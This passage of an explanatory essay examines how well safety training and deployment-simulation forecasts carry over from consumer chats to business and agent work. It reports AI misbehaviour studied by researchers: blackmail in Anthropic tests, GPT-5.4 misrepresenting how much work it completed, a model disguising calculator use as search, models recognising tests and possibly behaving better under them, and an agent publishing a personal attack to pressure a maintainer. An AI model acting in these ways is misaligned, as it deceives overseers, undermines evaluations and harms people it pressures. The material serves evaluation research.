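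Another of Anthropic's experiments came closer to changing the task mix. The researchers took chat prompts that they used to teach harmlessness through reinforcement learning and added tool descriptions and more elaborate standing instructions, leaving the users' messages unchanged. The tools were no use for the requests, but the model still improved faster on the agent tests. The post describes the effect as substantial in its introduction but as "small but significant" in its results section, which is the safer description. If the effect holds up, a company could get more out of consumer prompts by presenting them in settings that look more like business software.

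These tests involve dramatic misconduct, not everyday professional mistakes such as failing to mention that a dose is uncertain. Success on one test may also be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

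### Mixed results on other tasks

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI. The best mix reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a less successful attempt from March 2026. OpenAI trained a model roughly the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose the right action. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to those documents, but on agent tests it did no better than a model without the extra training. In chat tests it did somewhat better, but so did a third model trained on documents about AI systems that choose the wrong action.

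OpenAI gave these models no safety training afterwards, whereas Anthropic added training on harmless behaviour after training on its documents. This later training may explain the difference, and so may the documents themselves.

Other studies test whether safe behaviour carries over from one kind of agent task to another. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) reports a defence that researchers developed on 55 tasks involving files and then tested on eight other kinds of tools, including a database and an online shop. With the defence in place, attacks succeeded 0% to 6.8% of the time.

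*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) is less encouraging. Models learned by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in drone navigation and in work with customer records. They imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. If large chatbots are similar, skill at a kind of work missing from the training conversations may carry over better than the caution that work needs. A model could then write a convincing contract review without asking about a clause it had misunderstood.

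*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training to make agents more helpful. This suggests that a company can train a model on bought or simulated professional work and still keep most of the earlier safety gains.

### Individual and business conversations remain uncompared

None of these experiments measures how account type affects model behaviour. None compares the professional work of a model trained on conversations from individual accounts with that of a model trained on conversations from business accounts, and none varies the task mix in preference data while keeping the amount of data the same.

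How much of an improvement carries over from one task to another depends on the training data as well as on how different the tasks are. Ordinary chat data left Claude 4 prone to blackmail, while carefully written chat data nearly eliminated that behaviour in the same tests. A company that uses its consumer conversations well could therefore lose much less from excluding business data than one that uses them carelessly.

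The trainable pool is also better than the data behind Claude 4 in one respect, because individual plans now contain plenty of agent sessions. A company that trains on those sessions doesn't have to rely on behaviour carrying over from chat, though it may still have to for work that individual users rarely do, such as maintaining a large company's servers.

The experiments are much less informative about the difference between laypeople and professionals. A direct test would be to train a model on patients' questions and check whether it handles uncertainty well in discharge summaries. A model's refusal to reveal patient records wouldn't settle the question, because noticing that the records contradict each other is a different skill.

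### Tests built from consumer conversations

Even if a company replaces the missing training data, it may not know whether the model behaves well for business customers. Replaying real conversations is one way to predict how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had a newer model write another. A third model then graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

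The main experiments used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The researchers excluded conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, Temporary Chats and OpenAI employees. They don't mention ChatGPT Business, but its conversations were presumably missing too.

For technical reasons, the researchers also left out conversations with attached files. The tests therefore cover even less professional work than the trainable pool does, since a lawyer's contract or an analyst's spreadsheet is often attached as a file.

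Within these limits, the method works fairly well. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half between models, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests built from difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

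Some errors were much larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, forecasts that reused the previous model's rates were about as accurate as theirs.

OpenAI checks its forecasts against the same kind of consumer traffic after release, so both the forecast and the check would miss a failure that occurs only on business plans. The study found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented how much work it had completed in 259 of every 100,000 replies. The rate on business plans could be much higher or lower without this method detecting the difference.

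Rare work is hard to test even when it stays on individual plans. As an invented example, suppose that contract reviews make up one in 100,000 of the sampled conversations and that the model makes a serious mistake in one review out of 20. A sample of 1.3 million conversations would then include about 13 reviews, and there would be a roughly even chance that none contained such a mistake. If most of the 13 had attachments, OpenAI would have excluded those.

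Companies can write tests for the missing work, but models can often recognise them. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified about 99% to 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a handmade legal test could make it look safer than it is. Real business conversations may therefore be harder to replace in testing than in training. However, being able to recognise a test doesn't mean that a model thinks about it unprompted. The researchers found no explicit reasoning about alignment testing in GPT-5.2's runs on ordinary capability tests, but found it in 27% of runs designed to detect scheming.

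WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, gives some idea of what happens when test conversations differ from current use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with newer models to estimate how often they misbehave. The estimates were usually within about a factor of three of the rates in current ChatGPT traffic. But for six kinds of misbehaviour they considered most relevant to agents, including hiding uncertainty and lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

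The same post gives an average error of 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, including those six, so this average and the earlier figure can't use the same measure. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, and it supports the concern that simple chats are a poor guide to how agents behave. Another limitation is that the comparison was with ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agent sessions than Codex.

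OpenAI has tried a separate version of the method on agents, using about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees. Letting an unreleased model use real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so another model imitated the tools' responses. The imitation became hard to recognise when that model had access to the original session, the code and similar records. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

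Sessions from OpenAI's employees are a good substitute for some business coding, but those employees presumably produce few hospital records. OpenAI could also replay Codex sessions from individual users who allow training. Serious failures can occur in personal use too. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, a system that gives agents broad permissions for personal tasks. After a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to get the decision reversed.

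Companies can also build tests from failures after they happen. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI says it paused an internal deployment after several incidents and turned the failures into tests. It found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Business customers could report failures for the same purpose, but only the ones they notice.
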